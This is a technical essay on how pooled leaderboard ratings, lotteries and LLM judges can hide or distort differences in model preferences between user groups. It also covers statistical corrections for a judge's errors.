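Small samples make real cycles hard to recognise. Suppose A truly beats B 52% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time and A beats C 54% of the time, which fits a Bradley–Terry model. With 200 votes on each pair, the observed results would still form a cycle about 11% of the time. An evaluator who checked many groups and sets of three models would find plenty of cycles due only to chance.

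To test for soft intransitivity, an evaluator can compare L(A,C) with L(A,r) + L(r,C) in each group. For win rates near 50%, a discrepancy of 0.2 in log-odds corresponds to about 5 percentage points. A discrepancy of that size reaches two standard errors with roughly 1,200 votes on each of the three pairs in each group. The evaluator must also know who cast the votes, as Petrova and colleagues did.

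An evaluator who only needs to choose between A and C can avoid the problem by asking members of each group to compare the two directly. That takes one set of votes per group instead of three, and the result does not depend on whether preferences are transitive.

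## Elo and Bradley–Terry ratings that pool different groups

Each group can compare two candidates directly, but a leaderboard with hundreds of models can't collect votes on every pair from every group. It usually combines everyone's votes and gives each model one rating. These ratings can summarise the votes accurately and still hide a large minority who would rank the models in the opposite order.

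### Why Elo ratings depend on who voted last

After each vote, an Elo system updates the candidate's rating as follows:

new R_m = R_m + K × (S − E)

S is 1 if m won and 0 if it lost, E is m's chance of winning given the two ratings before the vote, and K sets the size of the update. r's rating moves by the same amount in the opposite direction. Suppose both models start at 1,400 and K is 32, the usual value for chess novices. If each model wins one of two votes, m finishes about 3 points behind r if it won the first and about 3 points ahead if it won the second.

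*Elo Uncovered* (Boubdir, Kim and colleagues, 2023) measured how vote order affects Elo ratings by simulating 1,000 votes between two models and then shuffling the votes. When one model won at least 60% of the votes, the ratings were stable in any order. When the models were almost equal, their ratings from a single order kept crossing, and a larger step size K made this worse. Human votes between two sizes of Dolly, an early open model, split 51–49, and the resulting ratings were similarly unstable. Boubdir and colleagues recommend averaging the ratings over at least 100 shuffles.

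Elo's sensitivity to recent results makes sense in chess because players improve and decline, but a fixed version of a language model does not change. If K is 32 and two models meet only each other, a vote loses half its influence on the rating gap after roughly eight more votes. Suppose 500 people from group g vote first and prefer m 70% of the time, and then 50 people from group h prefer it 30% of the time. The final ratings will on average predict a win rate for m of about 30%, so group g's votes will have almost no effect on the prediction.

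A Bradley–Terry fit uses all the votes at once, so their order makes no difference. For the same 550 votes, it gives m a win rate of 66%. Ignoring order is a clear improvement for models that don't change, but the result now depends on how many votes each group casts.

### Votes as weights

With two models, m and r, the pooled win rate is the average of the group win rates, weighted by each group's share of the votes. In the Arena votes that Khalaf and colleagues analysed, 71% of the prompts were in English and 7% in Chinese. Suppose m wins 60% of the votes on English prompts and 35% on all other prompts. Its pooled win rate is then 53%, and it ranks above r. If the English share fell below 60%, r would rank first even if the win rates within each group stayed the same.

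*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* explains that Arena's method gives extra weight to votes on pairs of models that it seldom matched. This corrects for how often each pair was compared but doesn't account for which users voted.

Pooling votes from groups with opposite preferences brings models' ratings closer together, because the votes offset each other. A small gap on a leaderboard can therefore mean that two models are about equally good for everyone, or that each is much better for a different group.

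*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* argues that the second explanation is the main one on Arena. In its data, opposing votes on the same pair of models cancelled out 72% of the votes that named a winner. This is weak evidence that groups disagree. The same figure would result if every user had a 64% chance of picking the better model, since 36 of every 100 votes would then cancel 36 of the other 64. The data don't identify voters, so the researchers could not separate disagreement between users from inconsistency within each user.

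The researchers have better evidence from language. Ratings fitted separately to each language were much more spread out than the pooled ratings, and they predicted the votes in their own language more confidently. Some of this must be overfitting, because the researchers tested each set of ratings on the votes they had used to fit it, and some groups had as few as 50 votes on 52 models. With so few votes, most pairs of models are never compared, and a ranking could agree with nearly every vote even if the voters had chosen at random. Ratings fitted to random groups of votes were less spread out, which suggests that language matters, provided those groups were equally small.

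### Two populations with identical win rates

Knowing everyone's language or age would not necessarily reveal the disagreement. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with six models, a to f, and two populations of users who always choose according to their own rankings.

| Population | Share of users | Rankings, from best to worst |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | a b c d e f |
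| 1 | 40% | f e d c b a |
| 2 | 10% each | a b c f d e; c b d f e a; c d a f b e; a e b f d c; b e d f a c; a d e f c b; a d e f b c; b c e f a d; b c e f d a; a c d f e b |

In both populations, the model earlier in the alphabet wins every comparison 60–40, so the average win rates are also the same, falling from 60% for a to 40% for f. A Bradley–Terry fit ranks the models a to f in both cases, and no other method that uses only pairwise win rates can distinguish the populations.

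Suppose users try the top three models and keep the one they like best. In population 2, every user finds their favourite this way, because it is always a, b or c. In population 1, the top three are the three worst models for 40% of users, whose favourite, f, is in last place. Replacing c with f would give these users their favourite, and the other 60% would still have theirs, a.

The evaluator could distinguish the populations by asking each user to compare f with a and then f with b. In population 1, 40% of users prefer f both times. In population 2, 40% prefer f to a and a different 40% prefer f to b, so nobody prefers f both times. This difference disappears when the evaluator reduces the votes to a win rate for each pair, because the win rates don't show which answers came from the same person.

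The same thing can happen within any demographic group. Suppose population 1 contains young and old users, and both age groups split 60–40 between the two rankings. Separate leaderboards for young and old users would match each other and the pooled one. Every model would satisfy win-rate parity exactly, and its worst-group win rate would equal its overall win rate. Yet 40% of each age group would still dislike all of the top three models.

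### Local stability

Haghtalab and colleagues propose a test that doesn't require the evaluator to name any groups. A set of k models is *locally stable* if, for every model outside the set, at most 1/k of users prefer that model to every model in the set. A ranking is locally stable if its top k models form a locally stable set for every k.

In population 1, the top two pass because the 40% who prefer f to both a and b are less than half. The top three fail because 40% is more than a third. The set of a, b and f passes easily.

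A shortlist of three can pass the test even if up to a third of users prefer the same missing model to everything on the list. A larger share can be dissatisfied if they want different missing models, because the test counts each model's supporters separately. The test doesn't protect a minority of 5% unless the shortlist has more than twenty models.

To build a stable set, the proposed algorithm first looks for a few models that suit many users. It then sets those users aside, looks for models that suit the rest, and repeats. It needs several comparisons from each user to identify who is still poorly served, and that number grows roughly in proportion to k.

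The researchers prove that, with enough data, at most about 16/k of users prefer any one model left off a shortlist of k models. For a shortlist of ten, that bound is 160%, which guarantees nothing. Their guarantee for a full ranking is about four times weaker. The case for the method at practical sizes therefore rests on simulations, where it did much better.

The main simulation used the 20 highest-rated models in a set of Arena votes and the 20 largest categories of prompts. It fitted a ranking to each category and generated artificial users whose rankings scattered around it, with more users for larger categories. With little scatter, the pooled Bradley–Terry ranking failed the test for the top four and the top five. With moderate scatter, it failed only for the top five. With a lot of scatter, it always passed, because no large group wanted the same missing model. Both versions of the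 new method passed at every length.

The simulation's details suggest that the failures were mild. An early preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first in two categories that made up 30% of the users, but sixth in the pooled ranking. The top four and top five failed when there was little scatter because 30% is more than a quarter and more than a fifth. But the second choices in those two categories were the final Gemini 2.5 Pro and a version of GPT-4o, which came first and second in the pooled ranking. These users missed their favourite but still had their next choice near the top, unlike the 40% in population 1. Local stability treats both cases alike because it uses rankings, which don't show how much a user loses.

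The simulated groups were also types of prompt rather than types of people. One of the two new rankings used 39,080 artificial users, half of whom made at least 24 comparisons each. Real Arena visitors have averaged fewer than three votes each, so the method would need data collected in a different way.

### Adding demographic groups to the rating

Petrova and colleagues took the more familiar approach of recording who their voters were. Their study, HUMAINE, comes from Prolific, a company that recruits research participants. It covered 28 models and grouped participants by country combined with age, ethnicity or politics. Participants held a conversation of at least three turns on a topic they chose, then named a winner or a tie on four specific qualities and overall.

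The researchers fitted one *hierarchical* model to all the votes. It gives each AI model a general skill, plus adjustments for each age group, ethnicity and political affiliation. Leaving out a constant scaling factor, the predicted advantage of m over r for a given user is

advantage = (skill of m − skill of r) + (adjustments of m − adjustments of r)

where the adjustments are the sum of those for that user's age, ethnicity and politics. The fit pulls all the adjustments towards zero unless the votes clearly support larger ones. This technique, *partial pooling*, keeps a group with few votes from getting an erratic ranking.

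For the overall leaderboard, the researchers weighted the adjustments by each group's share of the US and British populations in census data, so the result doesn't depend on how many people they recruited from each group. Census weights would also settle which average to use in the example where English and other prompts favour different models, but they would not produce a single ranking that suited both.

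The models' ranks differed about twice as much between age groups as between ethnic or political groups. Chance is unlikely to explain this, because the age groups were fewer and larger, so random error should have affected their rankings less.

These are differences in ranking, which votes can establish fairly well. If the members of a group share the same utilities but choose inconsistently, their win rates all move towards 50% but keep their order. Rankings, unlike gains, can therefore be compared between groups even when β differs.

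HUMAINE's rankings don't show which group benefits more from a model. Magistral Medium ranked first among the youngest Americans and fifth among the oldest. Suppose its utility is 6 for the younger group, just above every other model's, and 8 for the older group, for whom four other models are slightly above 8. The older users would then rank it lower but benefit more from it. The votes are equally consistent with the younger users benefiting more, because adding the same amount to all of a group's utilities doesn't change its votes.

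Older participants also declared more ties. When choosing an overall winner, participants aged 18 to 34 declared ties 9.7% of the time and those over 55 did so 12.5% of the time, a difference too small to change a win rate much. On reasoning and task performance, the tie rate rose from 32% to 39%. Petrova and colleagues suggest that older users find it harder to tell the models apart on this quality, though a greater willingness to declare ties would produce the same result.

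The statistical model uses one tie parameter per question for all ages, so it can fit more ties in an age group only by estimating that the AI models are more similar for that group. Some of the estimated difference in taste between age groups may therefore be a difference in how they use the tie button.

Summing the adjustments also assumes that age has the same effect in every ethnic and political group. Suppose m wins 70% of votes among young Democrats and older Republicans, but 30% among young Republicans and older Democrats, with all four groups the same size. Its win rate is then 50% among the young, the old, Democrats and Republicans. The adjustments would all be zero, and the model would predict 50% for everyone, although none of the four groups splits evenly. A separate adjustment for each combination would fix this, but each would have to be estimated from far fewer votes.

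### Choosing models by lottery

A Bradley–Terry ranking may not put the majority's choice first. Suppose a beats both b and c 55% of the time, while b beats c 95% of the time. Most users prefer a to b, but if each pair is compared equally often, b ranks first because its average win rate is 70%, compared with 55% for a.

A maximal lottery, which no alternative beats on average, always chooses model a in this case, because a beats every other model. When the best models form a cycle, they share the probability. The method doesn't need a scale of quality, and adding an exact copy of a model doesn't affect the other models' chances.

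Pooling still causes problems. Khalaf and colleagues give an example with three models and two languages. Among English speakers, model 1 beats models 2 and 3, and model 2 beats model 3. Among Spanish speakers, model 1 beats model 2, model 2 beats model 3, and model 3 beats model 1. The winner of each pairing wins 80% of the time. If each group were treated separately, English speakers would always get model 1, while Spanish speakers would get each model a third of the time.

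When English speakers cast 51% of the pooled votes, the lottery always picks model 1, even though 80% of Spanish speakers prefer model 3 to model 1. If the English speakers' share drops to 49%, the lottery picks models 1 and 3 about 49.5% of the time each.

Khalaf and colleagues propose a *robust lottery* that treats the groups separately. Its probabilities maximize its lowest win rate against any rival in any group. That lowest rate can't exceed 50%, because a rival could always use the same lottery. The table applies this rule to their example.

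| How often each model is used | Lowest win rate in English | Lowest win rate in Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 always | 50% | 20% |
| Each model a third of the time | 30% | 50% |
| Robust lottery: model 1 two thirds, model 2 one third | 40% | 40% |

The robust lottery doubles the guaranteed win rate for Spanish speakers, from 20% to 40%, but it does so by using model 2, which loses to model 1 in both languages. Both groups would prefer model 1 to the robust lottery by 60% to 40%. The lottery uses model 2 only because it does well against model 3. A higher guaranteed win rate against every possible rival therefore doesn't ensure that people get the answers they prefer.

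The results for Arena votes show who gains and who loses. Khalaf and colleagues report these win rates against the toughest rival in each language:

| Language of the prompt | Gemini 2.5 Pro always | Robust lottery |
|---|---|---|
| English | 48.7% | 45.2% |
| Polish | 47.8% | 43.9% |
| Chinese | 33.3% | 43.9% |
| Russian | 28.6% | 43.9% |

The robust lottery uses Gemini 2.5 Pro 36% of the time, DeepSeek R1 30%, an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick 27% and Claude Opus 4 7%. English and Polish lose 3 to 4 points, while Chinese gains 11 and Russian 15. Always using OpenAI's o3 would have been best for Polish alone, but the lottery never uses it.

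Chance may explain much of the low figures for Chinese and Russian. The 2,565 Chinese votes cover 253 pairs of models, or about ten votes per pair. If a model were exactly as good as its 22 rivals and was compared with each ten times, it would have a 71% chance of losing at least eight of the ten comparisons to at least one of them. When the researchers tested their lotteries on votes they had not used for fitting, the robust lotteries still had a higher worst-group win rate, both for languages on Arena and for ethnic groups in HUMAINE, with a modest loss for the groups that did best.

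Computing a robust lottery requires knowing the groups, and the lottery, like ratings, does not reflect disagreement within a group. In both of the six-model populations, model a beats every other model, so a lottery based on the population's win rates always picks a. If the evaluator could identify the two camps in population 1, the robust lottery would pick a and f half the time each. Everyone would get their favourite model half the time and their least favourite the other half.

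### Offering several models

Those users would be better off if they could choose. A service that offers both a and f gives everyone in population 1 their favourite. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* develops this idea with *portfolios*, small sets of models or rankings that should include at least one to suit each user.

The researchers split Arena votes by language, language family and task, fitted 389 rankings to them, and looked for a few rankings that together cover most votes. A ranking covers a vote if it gives the winner a high enough chance of winning. Five rankings together covered 96% of votes, while the pooled ranking covered 21% at the same threshold.

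The 96% coverage doesn't show that users fall into five groups with different tastes, because high coverage is easy to achieve with more than one ranking. For example, any ranking with wide gaps between the models can be paired with its exact reverse. Whichever model wins a vote, one of the two rankings will have predicted that result confidently, so the pair would cover nearly all votes even if users chose at random. A better test would assign each user to a ranking based on some of their votes and check how well it predicted their other votes. This requires knowing who cast each vote.

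The researchers also selected six models that covered twice as many votes as the six highest-rated ones. Each vote compares only two models, so they had to guess what the voter would think of the rest. They assumed that if a ranking predicts someone's vote well, that person also agrees with the rest of it. A vote for a over f reveals the voter's whole ranking in population 1, but in population 2, six different rankings put a above f and differ on almost everything else.

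A portfolio also helps only if users reach the right model. They might try several and settle on one, or the service might route each request by language or topic. If users stay with whichever model appears first, the portfolio works no better than a single model. Running several models also costs more, so the gain for users who switch has to justify the expense.

### The case for one rating

A single rating is easy to understand, and many decisions need a single answer. A school that can license only one assistant has to weigh its users' preferences against each other. A pooled rating does this with explicit weights, which come from vote counts or census shares.

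Pooling also makes better use of limited data, because every vote helps to rank every model. Separate ratings divide the votes into small groups and can produce rankings based on almost no evidence. In the Italian creative-writing votes, users compared Llama 4 Maverick with GPT-4.1 Mini, and o3 with an Amazon Nova model, but never compared a model from one pair with a model from the other. As *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* acknowledges, the Bradley–Terry fit still ranked all four.

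Users also often agree. In HUMAINE, a model's rank differed by an average of 2.8 places between an age group and the whole population. Two unrelated rankings of 28 models would differ by an average of 9.3 places per model, so most of the order stayed intact. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall and on all four specific qualities, and HUMAINE estimates a 95.6% probability that it was the best model overall. Khalaf and colleagues prove that when one model loses to no rival in any group, always choosing that model is a robust lottery. The groups then don't conflict over which model to pick, though some may still benefit from it more than others.

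However, an average shift of 2.8 places between age groups puts no limit on how much people of the same age disagree. Leaderboard operators can keep a single rating and check for such disagreement separately by asking a sample of users to compare one lower-ranked model with each of the top few. If a large share prefer the lower-ranked model every time, as 40% would in population 1, the shortlist is missing something they need.

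## Language-model judges whose errors differ between groups

Asking members of every group to compare answers is slow and expensive, so many evaluations, including Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, use a language model as the judge. The judge will sometimes pick an answer that the users would have rejected. If it does so more often in one group, or leans towards the candidate in one group and the reference in another, the reported win rates can differ between groups that prefer the candidate equally often, or match between groups that don't.

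### From the true win rate to the reported one

Leave ties aside, and treat the choices of a group's own members as the truth. A judge's *sensitivity* is the chance that it reports a win for m when the users prefer m. Its *specificity* is the chance that it reports a loss when they prefer r. The reported wins consist of real wins that the judge recognises and real losses that it mistakes for wins:

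reported win rate = true win rate × sensitivity + (1 − true win rate) × (1 − specificity)

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. Fiedler (2026) points out in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that it also holds for win rates.

*Judge quality*, J, is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. With J, the formula becomes

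reported win rate = J × true win rate + (1 − specificity)

A perfect judge has a J of 1, and the win rate it produces is the true rate. When J is 0, the judge produces the same win rate whatever the users prefer. In the table, users in both groups prefer m 60% of the time.

| Judge's errors | Group | Sensitivity | Specificity | J | Reported win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | g | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.8 | 58% |
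| Symmetric | h | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.3 | 53% |
| Lopsided | g | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.5 | 70% |
| Lopsided | h | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.5 | 40% |

Symmetric errors pull the win rate towards 50%, as inconsistent users do. When m is the weaker model, this raises its reported win rate. If users in both groups preferred m only 30% of the time, the same judge's win rates for m would be 34% in g and 44% in h, so m would seem to do better in the group where the judge makes more errors. Reported rates can also be equal when the true rates differ. A reported rate of 58% in both groups could mean a true rate of 60% in g and 77% in h.

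Lopsided errors distort the results more. The judge's verdicts show g preferring m and h preferring r, although the two groups have identical preferences. Overall accuracy reveals little of this problem, since the judge agrees with users in 78% of comparisons in g and 72% in h, and J reveals none of it because it is 0.5 in both groups.

An imperfect judge can still be useful for comparing groups. If its sensitivity and specificity are the same in both groups, the reported gap is J times the true gap, where J is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. When J is 0.5, true win rates of 70% and 55% would produce a reported gap of 7.5 points instead of 15, but the group with the higher true win rate would still have the higher reported rate.

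Studies of judges that grade single answers have found lopsided errors in both directions. *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026) measured a false positive rate of 43% for GPT-5.4. Adding a one-sentence instruction to judge conservatively brought the model closer to human annotators. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), three judges confirmed 89% to 98% of the rubric violations that experts had found, but they were stricter than the experts overall. In a pairwise comparison, errors become lopsided when the judge gives more weight than users do to some feature of one model's answers.

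### Accuracy across languages and cultures

Judges are more accurate in some languages than in others. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested seven judges on multiple-choice questions translated by professionals into 14 languages. Each judge saw a correct and an incorrect answer in the same language, in both orders, and had to pick the better one.

The judges did best in European languages, less well in Asian ones and worst in Swahili and Yoruba, where Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-30B-A3B did little better than guessing. The amount of available text can't fully explain this order, since the judges were more accurate in Italian than in Chinese or Japanese. The gap between English and other languages was small in maths and engineering and larger in psychology, business and economics. Most chatbot requests are more like those last three subjects than like maths problems,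 so testing a judge on maths would probably make it look more even-handed than it is.

A judge that picks at random gives every model a win rate of about 50%. An evaluator who relied on such a judge for Swahili would conclude that Swahili speakers have no preference between models.

*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) measured judge errors without human votes. The method damages a copy of a good answer, for example by cutting sentences, changing numbers or repeating passages, so the original should always win. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, judged such pairs in four languages. The last two columns of the table are calculated assuming that the judge's errors were symmetric.

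| Language | Picked the original | Same verdict in both orders | Implied J | Report for a true rate of 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 81.5% | 63% | 0.63 | 56% |
| Hindi | 83.5% | 67% | 0.67 | 57% |
| Arabic | 77.0% | 64% | 0.54 | 55% |
| Swahili | 66.0% | 48% | 0.32 | 53% |

The exact figures are uncertain because the 200 verdicts in each language all concern the same ten original answers. A frontier model would probably make fewer mistakes, but two real answers can be harder to tell apart than an original and a damaged copy.

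Some errors are hard to see even for a judge that is fluent in the language. *JuICE* (2026) covers stories, ideas and advice that models wrote for users in the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. Forty-four native speakers marked errors and checked each other's marks, with two language models proposing further errors. This process identified 7,470 errors in 1,050 responses. One story set in Bangladesh puts its character in a coffee shop, but a local reader would expect a roadside tea stall. Another uses jasmine as a pleasant city smell in Indonesia, where people associate it with funerals.

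The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had an F1 score of 0.51 at finding these passages. F1 combines the share of errors found with the share of flagged passages that are real errors. No judge found more than 48% of the errors that people had spotted themselves. The six best judges each found 36% to 72% of plain mistakes in language, but only 19% to 31% of cases of missing cultural context.

These judges marked errors rather than choosing between answers, but a judge that missed the same errors when comparing answers would bias the win rate. If m makes fewer cultural mistakes than r, users will often prefer m for a reason the judge misses, so the judge's sensitivity falls and the reported win rate is too low. If m makes more of them, specificity falls and the reported win rate is too high. *JuICE* also warns against using its scores to rank how well judges understand each culture, because the responses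 for different countries contained different kinds of errors.

A judge can also be closer to one group's views than to another's. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) tested seven open *reward models*, which are trained on people's comparisons to score answers and often serve as inexpensive judges. The models scored the possible answers to 493 American survey questions, and Elle compared these scores with the replies of 60 demographic groups. How closely the scores matched people's replies overall depended mainly on the model, but the ranking of groups from best to worst matched was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The scores were closest to the replies of people from the American South with less formal education.

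Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, compared the ratings of 23 open language models with those of real annotators on three qualities: how offensive, polite or intimate a text was. Without any instruction about whose view to take, every model came closest to college-educated annotators, and every instruction-tuned model was closer to White annotators than to Black or Asian ones. (Instruction tuning is the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.)

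The two studies' findings on education conflict, so evaluators can't assume that a judge favours graduates or non-graduates without testing it on the task in question. Both found that different models tend to share leanings, so using several judges may not cancel out bias. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of advertising in chatbot answers, found that a majority vote of eight judges matched human choices less often than one small judge trained on human preferences did.

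### Position, length and family resemblance

Many judges favour the answer in a particular position, usually the first. Suppose a judge can't tell the answers apart in 20% of comparisons for group g and 50% for group h, and picks the first answer in those cases. Otherwise it agrees with the users, who prefer m 60% of the time in both groups. If m's answer always comes first, m's win rate under this judge is 68% for g and 80% for h. If the evaluator shows every pair in both orders, the win rates are 58% and 55%.

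Swapping the order therefore removes most of the false gap with little effort. Some of the gap remains because each comparison that the judge decides by position still counts as half a win for each model. In KC's test, swapping the answers changed the verdict for more than half of the Swahili pairs and about a third of the Hindi pairs. Such inconsistent verdicts can also create cycles, in which model A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

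A judge's preference for long answers becomes a group bias when groups differ in how much detail they want. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) gives some evidence that they do. It used a language model to infer the principles behind votes in PRISM, a dataset of feedback on chatbot answers from about 1,500 people in 75 countries. The principles inferred for one group seemed to favor concise answers, while those for another often favored more detail. This evidence is weak because it comes from only 30 comparisons for the first group and 80 for the second, all chosen to involve a model that the group was known to like or dislike.

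Suppose m always writes the longer answer, and the judge picks the longer answer 80% of the time regardless of quality. Users in g like detail and prefer m 80% of the time, while users in h like brevity and prefer m 40% of the time. The judge gives m an 80% win rate in both groups, which meets win-rate parity exactly even though the users' own preferences differ by 40 points. The judge's sensitivity is 0.8 and its specificity is 0.2, so its J is 0.

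Some benchmarks adjust their scores for answer length. This adjustment would stop m from gaining an unfair advantage in h, but it would also take away wins in g that m earned by giving people the detail they wanted. An evaluator needs to know what each group thinks of long answers before deciding how much to adjust.

A judge's bias toward longer answers can also vary with the language. When KC padded an answer with repeated sentences, the judge preferred the padded version in 3 of 40 verdicts in English and 10 of 40 in Hindi. If m is wordier than r in both languages, such a judge would inflate m's win rate more among Hindi speakers.

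Judges also favour answers written by themselves or by related models. Those answers may really be better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) describes studies that try to separate bias from real differences in quality by using tasks with checkable answers or by adjusting for quality. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares how a judge ranks its own medical answer with how outside judges rank the same answer. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than the outside judges did. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias, so the judges must be reacting mostly to the text.

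The evidence that judges favour other models from their own family is weaker. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found, in a test of judges that handle both images and text, that Qwen models favoured other Qwen models in nine of twelve pairings. If each pairing were a coin flip, nine or more would favour Qwen about 7% of the time.

If a judge favours text that resembles its own, the bias will probably be strongest where the resemblance is closest. A candidate from the judge's family might write English much as the judge does but Swahili quite differently, and its win rate would then be inflated only among English speakers. In the JudgeArena comparisons, the judge, Gemma 4 31B, and the reference, Gemini 2.5 Flash, both came from Google. A bias towards the judge's own family would have lowered every candidate's win rate, and if it was weaker in Chinese, it would help to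 explain why all eight candidates did best in that language.

Judges can also favour a whole language because it is more familiar to them. Zhou and colleagues asked judges to choose between an English answer and one in another language. When the question was in English, most judges favoured the English answer even when it was wrong. When the question was in the other language, Aya Expanse 32B still favoured English nearly every time, while M-Prometheus-14B favoured the other language. If one of two models replies in English to a user who wrote in another language, a judge that favours English will undercount the wins of the model that replied in the user's language. Win rates for English speakers will be unaffected.

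The language bias may arise because judges prefer text that is predictable to them. *Perplexity* measures how surprising a text is to a model. Zhou and colleagues found only a weak link between perplexity and the judges' choices, with a correlation of −0.3 to −0.4, and the language of an answer still affected those choices when perplexity was equal. Adjusting for perplexity would therefore not remove the bias.

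### Judges that play a member of the group

An evaluator might try to avoid these problems by telling the judge whose preferences to estimate. UXBench Pro gives its judge a profile of the user, and MaxMin-RLHF also simulated its user groups. The best check is to compare such a judge's votes with those of the people it imitates.

In *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, Dong, Hu and Collier (2024) gave GPT-4 the profile of a PRISM participant and two answers that this person had compared, and asked which one the person preferred. GPT-4 was right 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If its errors were symmetric, J would be about 0.46, and a true win rate of 60% would be measured as 55%.

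GPT-4 also rated its certainty in each verdict out of 100. It was right in 91% of the roughly 120 cases it rated 80 or higher, and in 70% of the other 870. Keeping only the confident verdicts improves accuracy but discards nearly nine tenths of the data, and the remaining cases may be those where one answer is better for almost anyone.

Another result from the same paper suggests that GPT-4 hardly used the profiles. It was right in 73% of cases both when given only the least important characteristic from each profile (723 of 995) and when given the full profile (720 of 991). GPT-4 seems to have picked the answer that most people would like, which was usually also the one that the person in the profile liked. A judge that did this would produce much the same win rate for every group and hide real gaps between them.

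The profiles did help a little with survey questions about people's opinions, where accuracy rose from 59% with the least important characteristic to 63% with the full profile. People did about as well as GPT-4 on the same task. On 300 questions, the majority vote of three annotators who had read the profile was right 63% of the time, compared with 62% for GPT-4. Profiles of this kind may contain too little information about what a person wants. Newer models may use a profile better than GPT-4 did, but they would still be limited by the information in it.

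In other studies the profile did change the judge's verdicts, but not reliably in the right direction. Occhipinti and colleagues told their models to rate texts as, for instance, a Black annotator or a woman would, and checked whether the ratings moved closer to those of real annotators from that group. On average, profiles brought the ratings of base models, which had no instruction tuning, closer to those of every group. With instruction-tuned models, the kind people use as judges, profiles improved the match with White annotators and men but worsened it with Black and Asian annotators and with women.

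The largest errors came from ratings of offensiveness, where the judges exaggerated the differences between groups. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black annotators rated texts 0.052 higher than the average annotator, but giving the judges a Black annotator's profile raised their ratings by 0.080. Women rated texts only 0.003 higher than average, but a woman's profile raised the judges' ratings by 0.039. Larger models responded to profiles no better than smaller ones, at least up to 70 billion parameters, the largest size tested.

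Language models have similar problems when they simulate respondents to opinion surveys. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) compared simulated respondents with real ones in 110 cases where one demographic group supported a position more than another. The simulation got the direction right in 49 cases and wrong in 51, with ten ties. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) found that giving the model a respondent's profile had no consistent benefit and sometimes made results worse for small subgroups.

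Simulated members of a group are also too alike. In the first of those studies, two simulated people of the same sex, age band, education and region chose the same pair of options 46% to 47% of the time, compared with 4% to 8% for two real people with the same characteristics. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) argues that a model gives the answer one would expect from such a person far more consistently than real people do.

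That consistency is a serious fault when the judge is used to estimate win rates. Suppose 60% of older users and 45% of younger users prefer the shorter of two answers. A judge that has correctly learned that older users tend to prefer shorter answers may pick the shorter one for them every time and report a win rate of 100%. The same judge may report 0% for younger users. It would then show a gap of 100 points between the groups when the true gap is 15.

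Role-playing judges can make gaps between groups too small by ignoring the profile or too large by following a stereotype, and the reported figures don't show which. *Answering the persona, not the person* acknowledges that some studies with such judges have reproduced real rankings and contrasts between groups. An evaluator who wants to rely on such a match needs real votes from each group to confirm it, and can also use those votes to correct the judge.

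### Correcting the judge with human labels

The oldest correction is the *Rogan–Gladen estimator*, published in 1978 for medical screening. The evaluator collects a *calibration set*, a sample of comparisons on which both the users and the judge have voted, and uses it to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity. Solving the error formula for the true win rate then gives

estimated win rate = (reported win rate + specificity − 1) / J

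In the example with lopsided errors, the judge's win rates were 70% for g and 40% for h. With labels from each group, the estimates are (0.70 + 0.60 − 1) / 0.5 = 60% for g and (0.40 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.5 = 60% for h, which both match the true rate.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, tested this correction on human votes from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. They used a random tenth of the votes for calibration and the rest to check the result. The correction brought the estimated win rates of all six models closer to the human ones. But the 95% confidence intervals were 18 to 27 points wide on average, so a 10-point gap between two groups would have been undetectable.

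The intervals are wide because the formula divides by J. When J is 0.5, any error in the reported rate doubles in the corrected rate, and errors in the estimated sensitivity and specificity also have a larger effect than they would with a better judge. Lee and colleagues calculated that a judge with symmetric errors must agree with people at least 85% of the time for the corrected result to be more precise than the calibration votes alone, even if the judge's verdicts are free and unlimited. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier task.

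*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) uses the same labels differently. It doesn't estimate sensitivity and specificity but measures how far the judge's win rate is from the users' on the labelled comparisons, and subtracts the difference:

estimated win rate = judge's rate on all comparisons − (judge's rate − users' rate on the labelled ones)

Suppose a model wins 70% of 5,000 comparisons according to the judge. On 200 other comparisons that users have also voted on, the model's win rate is 72% according to the judge and 61% according to the users. The judge's figure is 11 points too high on those 200, so subtracting 11 points from 70% gives an estimate of 59%. A refinement of this method, PPI++, multiplies the judge's contribution by a factor that depends on how informative the judge is. If the judge is useless, the factor falls to zero and the estimate is the average of the human votes.

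*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that PPI is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen estimator in large samples. The table shows the standard errors that the paper's formulas give for the lopsided example, with 200 human labels in each group and unlimited judge verdicts.

| Method | Group g | Group h | Gap between g and h |
|---|---|---|---|
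| Rogan–Gladen | 5.5 points | 6.0 points | 8.1 points |
| Human labels alone | 3.5 points | 3.5 points | 4.9 points |
| PPI | 3.2 points | 3.5 points | 4.7 points |
| PPI++ | 2.9 points | 3.0 points | 4.2 points |

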